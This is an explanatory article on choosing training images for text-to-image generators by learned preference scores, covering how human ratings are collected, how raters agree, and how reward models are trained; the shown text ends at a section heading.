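# Using learned models of human preference to select training data for image generators

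## What it means to choose training images by predicted preference

A text-to-image generator, like Stable Diffusion, Imagen or Muse, is a neural network that makes an image from a written description, the prompt. These generators often make images that people dislike, such as a hand with six fingers, a floating lamp, or a scene missing something described in the prompt. One remedy is to train the generator further on better images, chosen by a second model. This preference model is trained on human ratings to predict how much people will like an image for a given prompt. Many papers call it a reward model, a term from reinforcement learning. It outputs a single number, the score, for each image and its prompt.

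### What a generator learns from

Image generators learn from very large numbers of captioned images, many of them taken straight from the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the open dataset behind the first versions of Stable Diffusion. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and paired each image with its alt text, the words a page supplies in case the image does not load. The captions vary in quality. A search of the dataset for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returns an image captioned "sun snow dog", and other captions contain search-engine keywords or product tags. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to discard about 90% of 50 billion pairs, which left just under 6 billion. This filter checks only whether the words match the picture, so a badly lit photograph of a dog passes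 as easily as a good one.

To train a diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, developers add random noise to the image in each image-caption pair, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction. After training on enough pairs, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that fits the prompt. The loss doesn't measure whether anyone would like the image. If many of the web's pictures of kitchens are blurred, a network with a low loss will make many blurred kitchens.

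In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also attribute problems to the difference between the data for this training and the prompts that users type. The common faults they list include wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people find unattractive, and harmful content. A generator's own images are no better as training data. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people inspect images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection that comes mainly from versions of Stable Diffusion, and found only about 10% free of visual faults. A developer who trained a generator on its own unsorted output would mostly teach it what it already does, including its faults.

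Pre-training is a generator's long first training on web data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of images. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta pre-trained a generator on 1.1 billion pairs and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 images. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions to 200,000, annotators cut that to 20,000, and a second group who understood photography picked the final 2,000. On a standard set of prompts, people found the fine-tuned generator's images more appealing than those of the pre-trained one 82.9% of the time. Dai and colleagues suspect that a well pre-trained generator can already make beautiful images but doesn't do so every time. They also thought the selection would be hard to automate fully because the images had to be so good, but choosing by predicted preference attempts to do so.

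### Four steps and one prompt

Liang and colleagues used the prompt "A cat sleeping on the ground using a shoe as a pillow" to show images from Muse, a Google generator, before and after fine-tuning. The same prompt can illustrate the procedure. The rules below are theirs, but the individual scores for the cat are only examples.

1. **People rate images.** Nobody has to rate the cat. Raters look at other images beside their prompts, such as one for "A panda riding a motorcycle" that He and Li (2024), in *Rich human feedback for text-to-image generation*, reproduce. It shows two pandas, with distorted noses and distorted wheel spokes. A rater can mark it down for plausibility, meaning freedom from visual faults, and for alignment with the prompt, meaning whether the image shows what the text asked for. Liang and colleagues collected such ratings for about 18,000 images.

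2. **A model learns to predict the ratings.** The preference model takes an image and its prompt and returns a score, and training brings that score close to what people gave. Afterwards it can score images that no person has looked at, as many as the developer can afford to generate.

3. **The scores select or weight images.** Muse makes eight images of the cat. Suppose their plausibility scores run from 0.43 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is to keep the best of the eight if it scores above 0.8, so one cat enters the fine-tuning set and seven drop out. Had the best cat scored 0.78, the prompt would have contributed nothing. This is filtering. Weighting would keep all eight and let the best count twice as much as the worst.

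4. **The generator trains on the result.** Muse now learns from the chosen images and their prompts as it would from any captioned pictures. The hope is that its first attempt at a new prompt will look more like the images that passed.

Filtering and weighting are two settings of one formula. Write $\ell_\theta(x_i, c_i)$ for the ordinary training loss of a generator with parameters $\theta$ on image $x_i$ and prompt $c_i$, and $s_i$ for the score. Fine-tuning then minimises

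$$\sum_i w_i \, \ell_\theta(x_i, c_i).$$

Filtering sets the weight $w_i$ to 1 for images that pass the rule and to 0 for the rest. Weighting makes $w_i$ rise with $s_i$.

The selected images depend on which score the rule uses. A plausibility score doesn't measure whether the shoe is present, so a rule using only that score could accept a flawless image of a cat asleep on a bare floor. Developers also choose where the candidate images come from. Muse learned from its own images here, but *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) selected from a public database of images that Stable Diffusion users had already made. Other developers apply learned scores to photographs from the web.

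### Other uses of the same score

A preference model can also be used without training the generator. The generator makes several images for each request, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, made 16 images per prompt and kept the best four. People judged that these fitted the prompt better than four random ones, with no loss of image quality. But every request needs the extra computation, and the generator itself doesn't improve. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared this method with reinforcement learning for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Picking the best of 16 takes about 16 times as much compute per prompt as making one image, so after about 134,000 prompts the extra images have used as much compute as 1,000 GPU-hours of training. Fine-tuning on selected images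 also needs its extra compute only once, before the generator is released.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator while it is producing images. In the common group-based form, the generator makes a batch of images for one prompt and the preference model scores them. An update then makes images that scored above the batch average more likely and those below it less likely, and the updated generator makes a new batch. Lee and colleagues expected that this might give better results than their own weighting method, partly because it trains on fresh images, but they put it off because it usually needs extensive tuning and engineering. Running it too long can also cause problems. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) warns of mode collapse, in which a generator loses its variety. Training can also favour images that the preference model wrongly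 scores highly. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against a preference score alone, and the score kept rising while the actual quality levelled off and then fell.

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection than the names suggest. In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the group-based objective that holds for small updates. Raising that bound amounts to minimising the weighted loss above, with each $w_i$ equal to the number of standard deviations by which an image's score exceeds its group's average. Images below the average get negative weights, so the generator learns to avoid them. The main remaining difference is that selection usually uses a fixed set of images, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones.

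One can also use the score to train the generator directly. Because a preference model is a neural network, one can compute how a small change in the image would change the score and carry that gradient back to the generator's parameters. Xu and colleagues call their method for doing this ReFL. Their generator removes noise in 40 steps. Predictions of the finished image all score low up to about the fifteenth step, but after the thirtieth, good and bad images receive different scores. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, and sends the gradient through that step only. Always using the last step made training unstable. Xu and colleagues call filtering and weighting "indirect" and say that these methods improve generators only mildly. ReFL, however, needs an unbroken path for gradients from the score to the generator, which Muse does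 not readily provide because it assembles images from discrete tokens.

Selection is simple by comparison, because its last step is ordinary training. It tends to be stable, because the images stay the same while the generator learns from them. It also works for any generator that can learn from captioned images. The fine-tuning recipe of Dai and colleagues, developed for one type of diffusion model, also worked on another type and on a masked transformer, the family that includes Muse.

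Choosing training images by predicted preference cannot teach a generator what no candidate image shows. How much this matters depends on whether the generator already succeeds occasionally. Wu and colleagues argue that it does, and that generators can produce what people prefer but lack "awareness" of it. Bhatnagar's counts, which measure correctness rather than taste, support this for most prompts, but not for those that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On position prompts, a person who looked through eight images from the original generator found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts, while a single image from the version after reinforcement learning was correct for 92%. On 20 prompts that this version could solve, the original generator failed in all of 128 tries, and with 1,024 tries it solved only half of them. Keeping the best of eight images would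 rarely yield a useful one on prompts like these 20. The developer can instead take candidates from photographs or a stronger generator, if suitable ones exist.

### From 2022 to 2026

Sorting training images by a learned rating slightly predates the full procedure. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes small models that predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. The LAION team ran one of them over the English part of LAION-5B, and the 600 million image-caption pairs with a predicted rating of 5 or more became training data for Stable Diffusion V1. These models take only the image as input, so an attractive image with the wrong caption still gets a high rating.

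Between February and April 2023, three groups introduced scores that take the prompt into account. In February, Lee and colleagues had raters mark images as good or bad and weighted the training loss by the predicted mark. In March, Wu and colleagues used the choices that people on a Discord server had made among images for their own prompts, and trained a generator on both preferred and non-preferred images. ImageReward, in April, used about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Liang and colleagues, in a paper released that December and presented at CVPR in 2024, replaced the single judgment with separate ratings and marks on the faulty parts of the image and the prompt, but left reinforcement learning to future work.

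By 2026, the most prominent use of preference models was to optimise generators against their scores. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes the usual order of training as pre-training on noisy web data, fine-tuning on curated images, and then optimising against preferences. The last step is meant to improve the generator beyond what imitating the curated images can achieve. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues trained preference models on five-point human ratings and used them in reinforcement learning. Their generator gained 78 points in a text-to-image arena, a public contest that turns people's votes between images into a chess-style rating. Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on about 5 million arena votes and combined it with explicit checks on the content of each image, which raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 points. Some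 developers skip the human ratings. *Lens* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4.1-mini, a general model that reads images and text, to supply the score.

Developers also rely heavily on selection at earlier stages of training. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) cut more than 200 million web images to 140 million using rules on resolution and compression and learned scores for aesthetics and technical quality, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) applies the same two score cut-offs. Discarding data is risky under any rule. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), adding one heuristic filter to the pre-training data lowered the generator's score for rendering text from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers dropped the filter. For fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues had a generator make images for 10,000 prompts and for rewordings of them, ranked the images by a mixture of three learned scores, and trained on only 100. By automatic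 measures, the resulting model beat methods that had used thousands of preference pairs (two images for the same prompt, with one marked as better).

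## Collecting detailed human ratings of generated images

A preference model can learn only what its raters recorded. If each image has a single score, nobody can tell later whether a low score meant a deformed hand or a missing shoe. For RichHF-18K, the collection of ratings behind the Muse experiment, Liang and colleagues therefore had raters give separate scores and mark the faults. This takes much longer than choosing between two images, so anyone planning a collection has to decide whether the added detail justifies the extra time.

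### Choosing the images

Liang and colleagues took their images from Pick-a-Pic, aiming for a balance of subjects and mostly photorealistic images, which have wide uses. They used PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about pictures, to determine whether each image was photorealistic and which of five categories fit it best: human, animal, object, indoor scene or outdoor scene. They checked its answers by hand and found them generally reliable. They then sampled 17,000 images with their prompts and split them at random into 16,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, which means choosing the training settings. For the final test, they used another 1,000 images from Pick-a-Pic's own test set.

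To save time and avoid confusion, Liang and colleagues dropped prompts that had fewer than 3 or more than 20 words, were not in English, or contained emoji. Raters also flagged and skipped inappropriate images, which left about 15,700 of the 16,000 images in the training set.

These rules limit what a model can learn from the ratings. The dataset has no long prompts with many requirements, which are the hardest to follow. The images are also balanced across five categories but not within them. Liang and colleagues note that people, dogs and cats dominate Pick-a-Pic, so an image in the animal category is still likely to show a pet. They left finer balancing to later work because the list of possible subjects is endless.

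### What a rater does with one image

The guidelines define six kinds of visual fault:

- distorted bodies or faces, including missing and extra parts
- distorted objects, such as furniture or vehicles
- distorted, nonsensical or misspelled text
- scenes that are unrealistic or hard to understand
- excessive blur
- any other fault

The first four do not apply to anything the prompt requests, so a second head is correct if the prompt is for a two-headed dog. Blur is acceptable when one part of the image is in focus.

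Another six definitions cover misalignment with the prompt: something missing, a wrong attribute, a wrong action, a wrong number, a wrong position, or some other inconsistency. Each comes with an instruction on what to click. For a wrong colour, the rater clicks on the colour word and on the object. For a missing object, the rater clicks only on the word, because there is nothing to click on the image. Every definition has between 4 and 10 examples.

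All 27 raters trained with these guidelines and went through a calibration before they started. For each image, a rater then worked in this order:

1. Look at the image and read the prompt, searching the web for any unfamiliar name. If the prompt is full of strange concepts, skip it.
2. Click points on the image, red for visual faults and blue for places that don't match the prompt.
3. Click on the misrepresented words.
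4. Give scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, alignment with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

Liang and colleagues put everything on one screen so that raters would base their scores on the faults they had just marked. But someone who has spent two minutes searching for faults could score an image more harshly than someone who merely looks at it.

Each point stands for a disk with a radius of 1/20 of the image's height. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, the radius is 25.6 pixels and the disk covers about 2,060 of the 262,144 pixels, or about 0.8% of the area. A few clicks can cover a badly drawn hand, but covering a tenth of the image would take at least 13. Liang and colleagues chose points over boxes because points are much faster to mark and can cover regions of any shape.

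Collecting the ratings took about 3,000 rater-hours. Three people rated each of the 18,000 images, for a total of 54,000 ratings. Each rating took about 3.3 minutes on average, and each rater did an average of about 2,000 ratings over 111 hours.

### From three raters to one label

Liang and colleagues convert each rater's score $s$ to a scale from 0 to 1 by computing $(s-1)/4$, then use the mean as the image's label. If the three raters give an image 4, 4 and 5 for plausibility, the converted scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and the label is 0.83.

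With three raters and five possible marks, the mean can take only 13 values, each 1/12 apart. No value falls between 0.75 and 0.83, so a one-point change by one rater can move an image's label past 0.8, the threshold in the Muse experiment. That threshold applied to predicted scores, which vary continuously, but the preference model learned to predict them from these coarse labels. The mean also hides disagreement. Scores of 5, 5 and 3 average to 0.83, although one rater was much less satisfied than the others.

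A word in the prompt is labeled as misrepresented when at least two of the three raters click on it. For example, one image in the collection has the prompt "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", and its final label marks "two", "watering" and "greenhouse" as misrepresented.

Each rater's points are turned into a map with the value 1 inside the disks around them and 0 elsewhere, and the three raters' maps are averaged into a heatmap. A place that all three marked gets 1, and a place that only one marked gets 0.33. A problem that only one rater noticed therefore stays on the heatmap, although it is dropped from the word labels. Few heatmaps are empty, because a single click is enough to leave a mark. Of the 995 test images, only 69 have an empty fault map and 144 have an empty misalignment map.

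### How far the raters agreed

All three raters gave the same score for about 25% of the images, and their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%. Three people choosing at random among five scores would all agree 4% of the time and stay within one point 23% of the time. Chance agreement would be higher here because the actual scores cluster around the middle of the scale, so the 85% is weaker evidence of consistency than this comparison suggests. On the remaining 15% or so of images, at least two trained raters differed by two points or more, which limits how closely any model can predict a single rating.

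The points have a more systematic error. Liang and colleagues noticed that raters marked faces and hands more often than necessary. Faces and hands do have more faults than other parts of Pick-a-Pic images, but people also look at them first. Frequent feedback made the raters less fussy, and Liang and colleagues consider the remaining error minor. *GeneVA* (2025), a collection of faults in generated videos, limited people to marking five faults per video, so that they would report what stands out instead of over-scrutinising. A similar limit would suit images too, though a badly broken image could have more than five real faults.

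Misalignment is harder to locate than a visual fault. Liang and colleagues found that it was unclear how to mark an absent object, and they suspect that the resulting noise is why their model predicted misalignment maps less well than fault maps. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes an image from a similar collection that has one cat too few and a dog that the prompt didn't ask for. Most people clicked on the dog in the foreground, which gives a model little information about the missing cat. Having people click on words in the prompt avoids this problem, because the missing object is still named there.

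### Simpler formats and what each is good for

The simplest rating labels an image as good or bad. Lee and colleagues showed labellers three images at a time for prompts such as "Two blue dogs in the forest" and asked only whether each image matched the prompt. The criterion is clear for such prompts, and the labels quickly show where a generator is weak. Labellers rated 70% of images good when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34% when it specified a number. They could skip hard cases, and skipped 5%. However, binary labels don't record partial success, so an image with four of five requested dogs is rated as bad as one with none. Lee and colleagues expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts.

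Choices that people make for their own purposes take almost no effort to collect. On the Discord channel that Wu and colleagues used for HPD v1, their first Human Preference Dataset, a user typed a prompt, a bot returned several images, usually four, and the user sent one back to have it refined. These exchanges have a fixed form, so a simple script could extract the choices from the chat history. The person choosing had also written the prompt and knew what it was meant to produce. Other people found these choices hard to guess, picking the user's image 42% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing. However, the choices don't include the users' reasons. Since users were asking for a refinement, they may even have picked the most promising image rather than the best finished one.

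Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app to collect such choices. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images or two without allowing ties, but two images with ties gave the best agreement and kept users most engaged. To keep out careless or abusive users, they required a Gmail or Discord login, banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app, and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time.

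Friends and colleagues of the Pick-a-Pic team predicted the users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, against 56.8% for random guesses. A prediction earned half a point when only the predictor or only the user called a tie. Kirstain and colleagues take this result as a reason to collect preferences from real users instead of outside experts, who don't know what the user had in mind. A drawback of voluntary use is that nobody controls which prompts people write or how long they keep using them. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, calculated that 35% of the Pick-a-Pic comparisons come from prompts that recur more than 50 times, although these make up under 5% of the distinct prompts.

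Paid raters can instead rank several images at once, which produces many comparisons for each prompt they read. A ranking of $k$ images without ties contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so four images give 6 and nine give 36. For the ImageReward collection, Xu and colleagues had annotators drag 4 to 9 images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. Nine images therefore produce at least four tied pairs, which leaves at most 32 usable pairs. Before ranking, the annotators gave each image seven-point scores for alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for specific problems. They could not submit a ranking that contradicted these scores.

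Xu and colleagues hired only people who agreed well enough with the researchers and with other annotators on a test, and quality inspectors checked every annotation. Even so, two annotators agreed on only 65% of pairs on average, and two researchers on 71%. For HPD v2, a larger successor to the Discord collection, Wu and colleagues tested applicants on 300 groups of images and hired 61% of the applicants. Because taste has no fixed standard, they sometimes accepted people whose rankings differed from the checkers' if they could explain their choices. Agreement was 93% when raters compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but 65% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, so high agreement can simply reflect easy pairs.

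Open voting yields the most data. Ban and colleagues trained on votes cast in the Arena between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026, about 12,000 a day, on images from more than 100 generators. They first removed poor prompts and votes from careless voters. The votes come from real users, and new generators are added as they appear, so the data don't go out of date as a fixed collection does. But Ban and colleagues found that votes contain little information about details, such as whether every requested object is present.

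| Collection | Who judged | One judgment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K (Liang and colleagues) | 27 trained raters | Four scores, points and words | 18,000 images, three raters each |
| Prompt-match labels (Lee and colleagues) | Several labellers | Good, bad or skip | 27,528 images |
| HPD v1 (Wu and colleagues) | 2,659 Discord users | One image out of two to four | 25,205 choices |
| Pick-a-Pic (Kirstain and colleagues) | 4,375 users of a web app | Better of two images, or a tie | 583,747 training comparisons |
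| ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) | Trained annotators | Ranking of 4 to 9 images, with scores | 136,892 pairs |
| HPD v2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 labellers and 7 checkers | Ranking of 4 to 10 images | About 798,000 pairs |
| Arena votes (Ban and colleagues) | Visitors to a public site | Choice between two images | About 5 million votes |

Comparisons suit a developer who wants one score for general appeal. They are quick, and nobody has to define what a score of 4 means. But a developer who wants to filter for plausibility alone, as in the Muse experiment, needs a separate rating for plausibility.

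### Detailed collections since 2025

Newer detailed collections change the number of raters, the description of each fault or the way of marking it. Kuhlmann-Joergensen, writing for the annotation company Rapidata, describes a version of the RichHF method in which 152,684 people made 1.5 million small annotations on 13,000 images. At least 20 people rated each image for style, coherence and alignment. If crowd members were as careful as trained raters, the random error in a mean of 20 ratings would be about 2.6 times smaller than in a mean of three. They may well be less careful, and Rapidata gives more weight to people who did well on earlier tasks. People marked problem areas only on low-scoring images, with at most three points each, so nobody spent time searching high-scoring images for faults.

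Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, criticise RichHF-18K for marking every fault with the same kind of dot, so that a model cannot tell a fused finger from a warped chair. They also note that its images come from older generators and include few correctly drawn hands. A model that rarely sees a good hand may learn that any image with hands is faulty, and marking too many faults would make this worse. Their own dataset has about 340,000 images, mostly from newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Annotators first label each image as normal or faulty, then add as many specific labels as apply, such as abnormal human anatomy or a deformed hand. About half of the images are normal, which gives a model many more good examples to learn from. The share of faulty images ranges from 37% for FLUX.1-dev to 60% for Stable Diffusion 3. However, most of the images have no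 marked fault locations.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, object to the disks because the size of a marked region then depends on the radius rather than the fault. For SDG-30K, 112 annotators drew boxes on 30,096 images from four recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev. Each box marks one fault and has a label for its type and a short reason. Annotators had to name the evidence, for example that the left hand has six fingers, and could not just write "looks wrong". Deliberate stylisation, such as a cubist face, did not count as a fault. After the first pass, annotators checked the whole image again for missed faults. The work took about 1,085 person-hours, or 2.2 minutes per image. RichHF-18K took ten minutes per image, mainly because it had three people rate every image and SDG-30K did not.

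Annotators often disagreed about where the faults are, even when they marked them with boxes. Sixteen new annotators marked the test images again, and Zhang and colleagues counted two boxes as a match if they overlapped on at least half of their combined area. Only 28% of the boxes for visual faults and 41% of those for misalignment had a match in the other set. Misalignment boxes are on average almost ten times as large, which probably makes them easier to match. A box gives more information about a fault than a dot does, but by this measure another careful person would often draw it elsewhere or not at all.

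Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from Google, to rate the importance of every marked fault from 1 to 100. When people checked 500 of these ratings, they chose the same importance level as Gemini, out of five, for 65% and the same or a neighbouring level for 97%. Using Gemini saves a great deal of work, but it means that the importance ratings don't come from the annotators.

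In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images separately on seven scales, including anatomy, style and whether the requested objects are present. Their agreement was above chance on all seven. That is a weak standard, but it shows that people can judge these qualities separately to some extent.

### What the instructions put first

Whoever writes the rating instructions decides which image raters should prefer when one looks better and the other follows the prompt more closely. For the prompt about the cat and the shoe, one image might show a beautiful cat on a bare floor, while another includes the shoe but is dull and has a slightly blurred paw.

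Lee and colleagues count only the match with the prompt, so under their rule the image with the shoe is good and the beautiful one is bad. The HPD v2 guidelines reverse this judgement. Under them, raters may consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and they rank the image with better looks and fewer distortions first even if the other matches the prompt better. They use the prompt mainly to decide between images of similar appeal. A preference model trained on such ratings learns to favour attractive images over accurate ones.

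Xu and colleagues also rank fidelity (objects having their proper form) and harmlessness above matching the prompt in most cases. They make an exception when one image clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in the other respects, unless the fault is in a sensitive area such as a person's body. The image with the shoe would probably win under this exception. Raters for RichHF-18K score these qualities separately, so the beautiful cat gets a high score for plausibility and a low one for alignment. They have to weigh the two against each other only when they give the overall score.

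These datasets are therefore not interchangeable, even when their labels are all called human preference. A developer who merged them would train one model on contradictory answers to the same question.

The wording of a question also affects the ratings. Rapidata got the best results for coherence by having people rate how many errors an image has, with 5 for the most, and then reversing the scale. Defining the points on a scale helps raters use it in the same way. In the ImageReward instructions, a 4 for fidelity means an obvious mistake that doesn't spoil the picture, such as a tyre separated from a car. The annotators for HPD v2 and ImageReward worked with machine translations of the prompts, and the guidelines for HPD v2 warn that translation may garble names. Some low ratings for prompt-following may therefore reflect errors in the translation rather than in the image.

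### Choices to fix before collection starts

- Decide what the scores will select for, and write down which image wins in a conflict. If the purpose may change later, collect separate scores.
- Choose images from the kind of generator that the preference model will have to judge, with enough correct examples of difficult subjects. Clean the prompts if necessary. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove style words for HPD v2, because 15% of the prompts in their source named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski.
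- Set the number of raters separately for training and testing. In HPD v2, one person ranked each training group, which bought more variety, and ten people ranked each test group, which made the test more reliable.
- Give raters a way to report that nothing is wrong. The platform for SDG-30K accepted no image without a box, so annotators drew a dummy box on clean images and tagged it "no-problem".
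- Set test prompts aside at the start. Kirstain and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from 1,000 different users for validation and testing, and kept every other image for those prompts out of the training set.
- Run a pilot. Wang and colleagues revised their guidelines and interface over several rounds with expert annotators before the main work began.
- Keep each person's original answers under an anonymous identifier, as well as the merged label. Pick-a-Pic has such identifiers, which allowed *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) to model the individual taste of 631 users three years later. HPD v2 has none, so nobody can now separate one annotator's taste from another's.

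## Training a model to predict the ratings

A developer usually builds a preference model by adding a small output layer to a network already trained on images and text, then training the result on the human labels. The kind of label determines the loss function. The starting network, called the backbone, has the largest effect on how much computation each score takes.

### A loss for each kind of label

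When every image has its own rating, the usual loss is the squared error $(y - s)^2$, where $y$ is the label and $s$ the score. Liang and colleagues use it for their four scores, and Lee and colleagues for good and bad labels, coded as 1 and 0. The score that minimises this loss is the average label of the images that the model cannot distinguish. If people call seven in ten such images good, the best score is 0.7, which a developer can read as the probability that a person will call such an image good.

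This averaging affects filtering. Suppose a model cannot determine whether raters would give an image with a half-hidden hand a plausibility label of 1 or 0.5. If both are equally likely, its best prediction is 0.75, and the image falls below a cut-off of 0.8. A high cut-off therefore favours images whose ratings are easy to predict, as well as good images.

Comparisons contain no absolute ratings, so they need a different loss. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each image a score and derives the probability of a choice from the margin, the difference between the two scores:

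$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the image the rater chose. Suppose a picture of a cat using a shoe as a pillow scores 1.2, and a picture of the cat on a bare floor scores 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the model gives the first picture a 69% chance of being preferred. If the rater chose the first picture, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient with respect to the margin is more than twice as large (0.69 against 0.31 in magnitude). Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore have the most influence on training, even when they are mistakes.

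Disagreement between raters keeps the margins small. If 65% of people prefer one image over another, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.62, and a larger margin would make the model overconfident. Xu and colleagues split each ranked list into pairs and apply the same loss to every pair that isn't tied.

This loss depends only on the margin between two images' scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every image for one prompt would not change the loss, so training does not ensure that scores for different prompts are comparable. This is not a problem when picking the best of several images for the same prompt. Using a single cut-off for all prompts is riskier, because it works only if the network happens to have learned scores that are comparable across prompts. A cut-off chosen for one preference model also cannot be reused for another, because their scales can differ. Xu and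 colleagues scored six generators with ImageReward and got averages from −1.24 to 0.26, while HPSv3, a later model, gives the generator Kolors an average of 10.55.

Some people choose one image from several, as the Discord users behind HPD v1 did. The Bradley-Terry formula then extends to a softmax over all $n$ images:

$$P(\text{image } i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

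For four images with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 43%, 26%, 16% and 16%. The loss is again $-\log P$ for the chosen image. With two images, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A developer could instead split the choice into three pairs, each with the chosen image as the winner, but this would treat one decision as three independent ones.

### Making the score depend on the prompt

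In a set of good and bad labels, each image usually appears with only one prompt. A model can then do fairly well by learning which images look good and ignoring the text. Lee and colleagues counter this with an extra task. They take an image labelled good, such as a red dog, and write altered prompts for it, such as "Blue dog" and "Green dog". The model scores the image with each prompt and has to pick out the original. Here the softmax runs over prompts $c_j$ for one image $x$:

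$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x, c_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{s(x, c_j)/T}}$$

The total loss is the squared error on the human labels plus 0.5 times $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the true prompt. The second term uses only images labeled good, because a bad image generated from a prompt for a red dog may show a blue one.

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the probability. Lee and colleagues set it to 2, and their scores lie between 0 and 1. With a single altered prompt, even perfect scores (1 for the true prompt and 0 for the altered one) give the true prompt a probability of only 62%. The extra loss therefore never reaches zero and always pushes the scores of the true and altered prompts further apart.

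The task needs no further human labels, and it made the model's predictions more accurate on both familiar and new prompts. The task was easy to set up because all the prompts follow a template of number, colour, object and place. The published pseudocode draws all four at random, so most altered prompts differ from the original in several ways and are easy to reject. Changing a single word would make the test harder. For free-form prompts, a developer would need a language model to write the altered versions, and someone would have to check that these no longer fit the image.

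### RAHF, a model with several outputs

Liang and colleagues call their preference model RAHF, for Rich Automatic Human Feedback. It predicts everything their raters recorded: the four scores, the two heatmaps and the misrepresented words.

The image encoder, a vision transformer with 12 layers, cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each square into a token, a list of 768 numbers. The words of the prompt become tokens too. RAHF then joins the two sequences of tokens end to end and passes them through the 12-layer encoder of T5, a Google language model. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with information from all the others.

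Liang and colleagues chose this joint encoder because their tasks require information to flow both ways between the image and the text. The model can mark where an image contradicts the prompt only if the image tokens have information from the text, and it can mark "shoe" as missing only if the token for that word has information from the image.

Three kinds of output layers, or heads, use the resulting tokens:

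- **Scores.** The model arranges the image tokens in a grid and passes them through four convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring squares, and three ordinary layers. The result is one number between 0 and 1.
- **Heatmaps.** Two convolutional layers come first, then four layers that each double the height and width of the grid. Doubling four times multiplies each side by 16, which takes the map from one value per square back to one per pixel.
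- **Words.** A T5 decoder, the half of T5 that generates text, writes the prompt out again and adds a suffix to each misrepresented word. If the prompt is "a yellow cat" and the image shows a black one, the suffix goes on "yellow".

The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared error of the scores, the squared error of the heatmaps at each pixel, and a cross-entropy loss for the words. The cross-entropy for each word in the target text is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that word.

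Liang and colleagues tried two ways of producing so many outputs. The first version of the model has seven heads, one for each output. The second has three, one for each kind of output, and puts the name of the task, such as "implausibility heatmap", in front of the prompt. Both versions predict scores about equally well. But for the map of visual faults, the version with task names had about a quarter less error than the one with seven heads, which did worse than a plain image network, ResNet-50. Liang and colleagues suggest that with separate heads, the same tokens have to serve all seven tasks, whereas a task name lets the model adapt the tokens to one task.

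Separate heads give every output in one pass. With task names, the joint encoder has to run again for each output, though the image encoder needs to run only once because it never receives the text. Filtering by plausibility alone takes one pass with either version.

Liang and colleagues trained the model on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 20,000 steps of 256 examples each. That is 5.1 million examples from fewer than 16,000 rated images, so each image was used hundreds of times. To add variety, they cropped the image half the time, keeping at least 80% of its width and height, and cropped the heatmaps to match. They altered the brightness, contrast, colour and compression 10% of the time, and converted the image to greyscale 10% of the time. These changes can make the original scores wrong, which is a risk for anyone who copies the settings. For example, a crop can remove the deformed hand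 that earned a low score, and an image of a yellow cat no longer matches its prompt in greyscale.

### From CLIP to vision-language models

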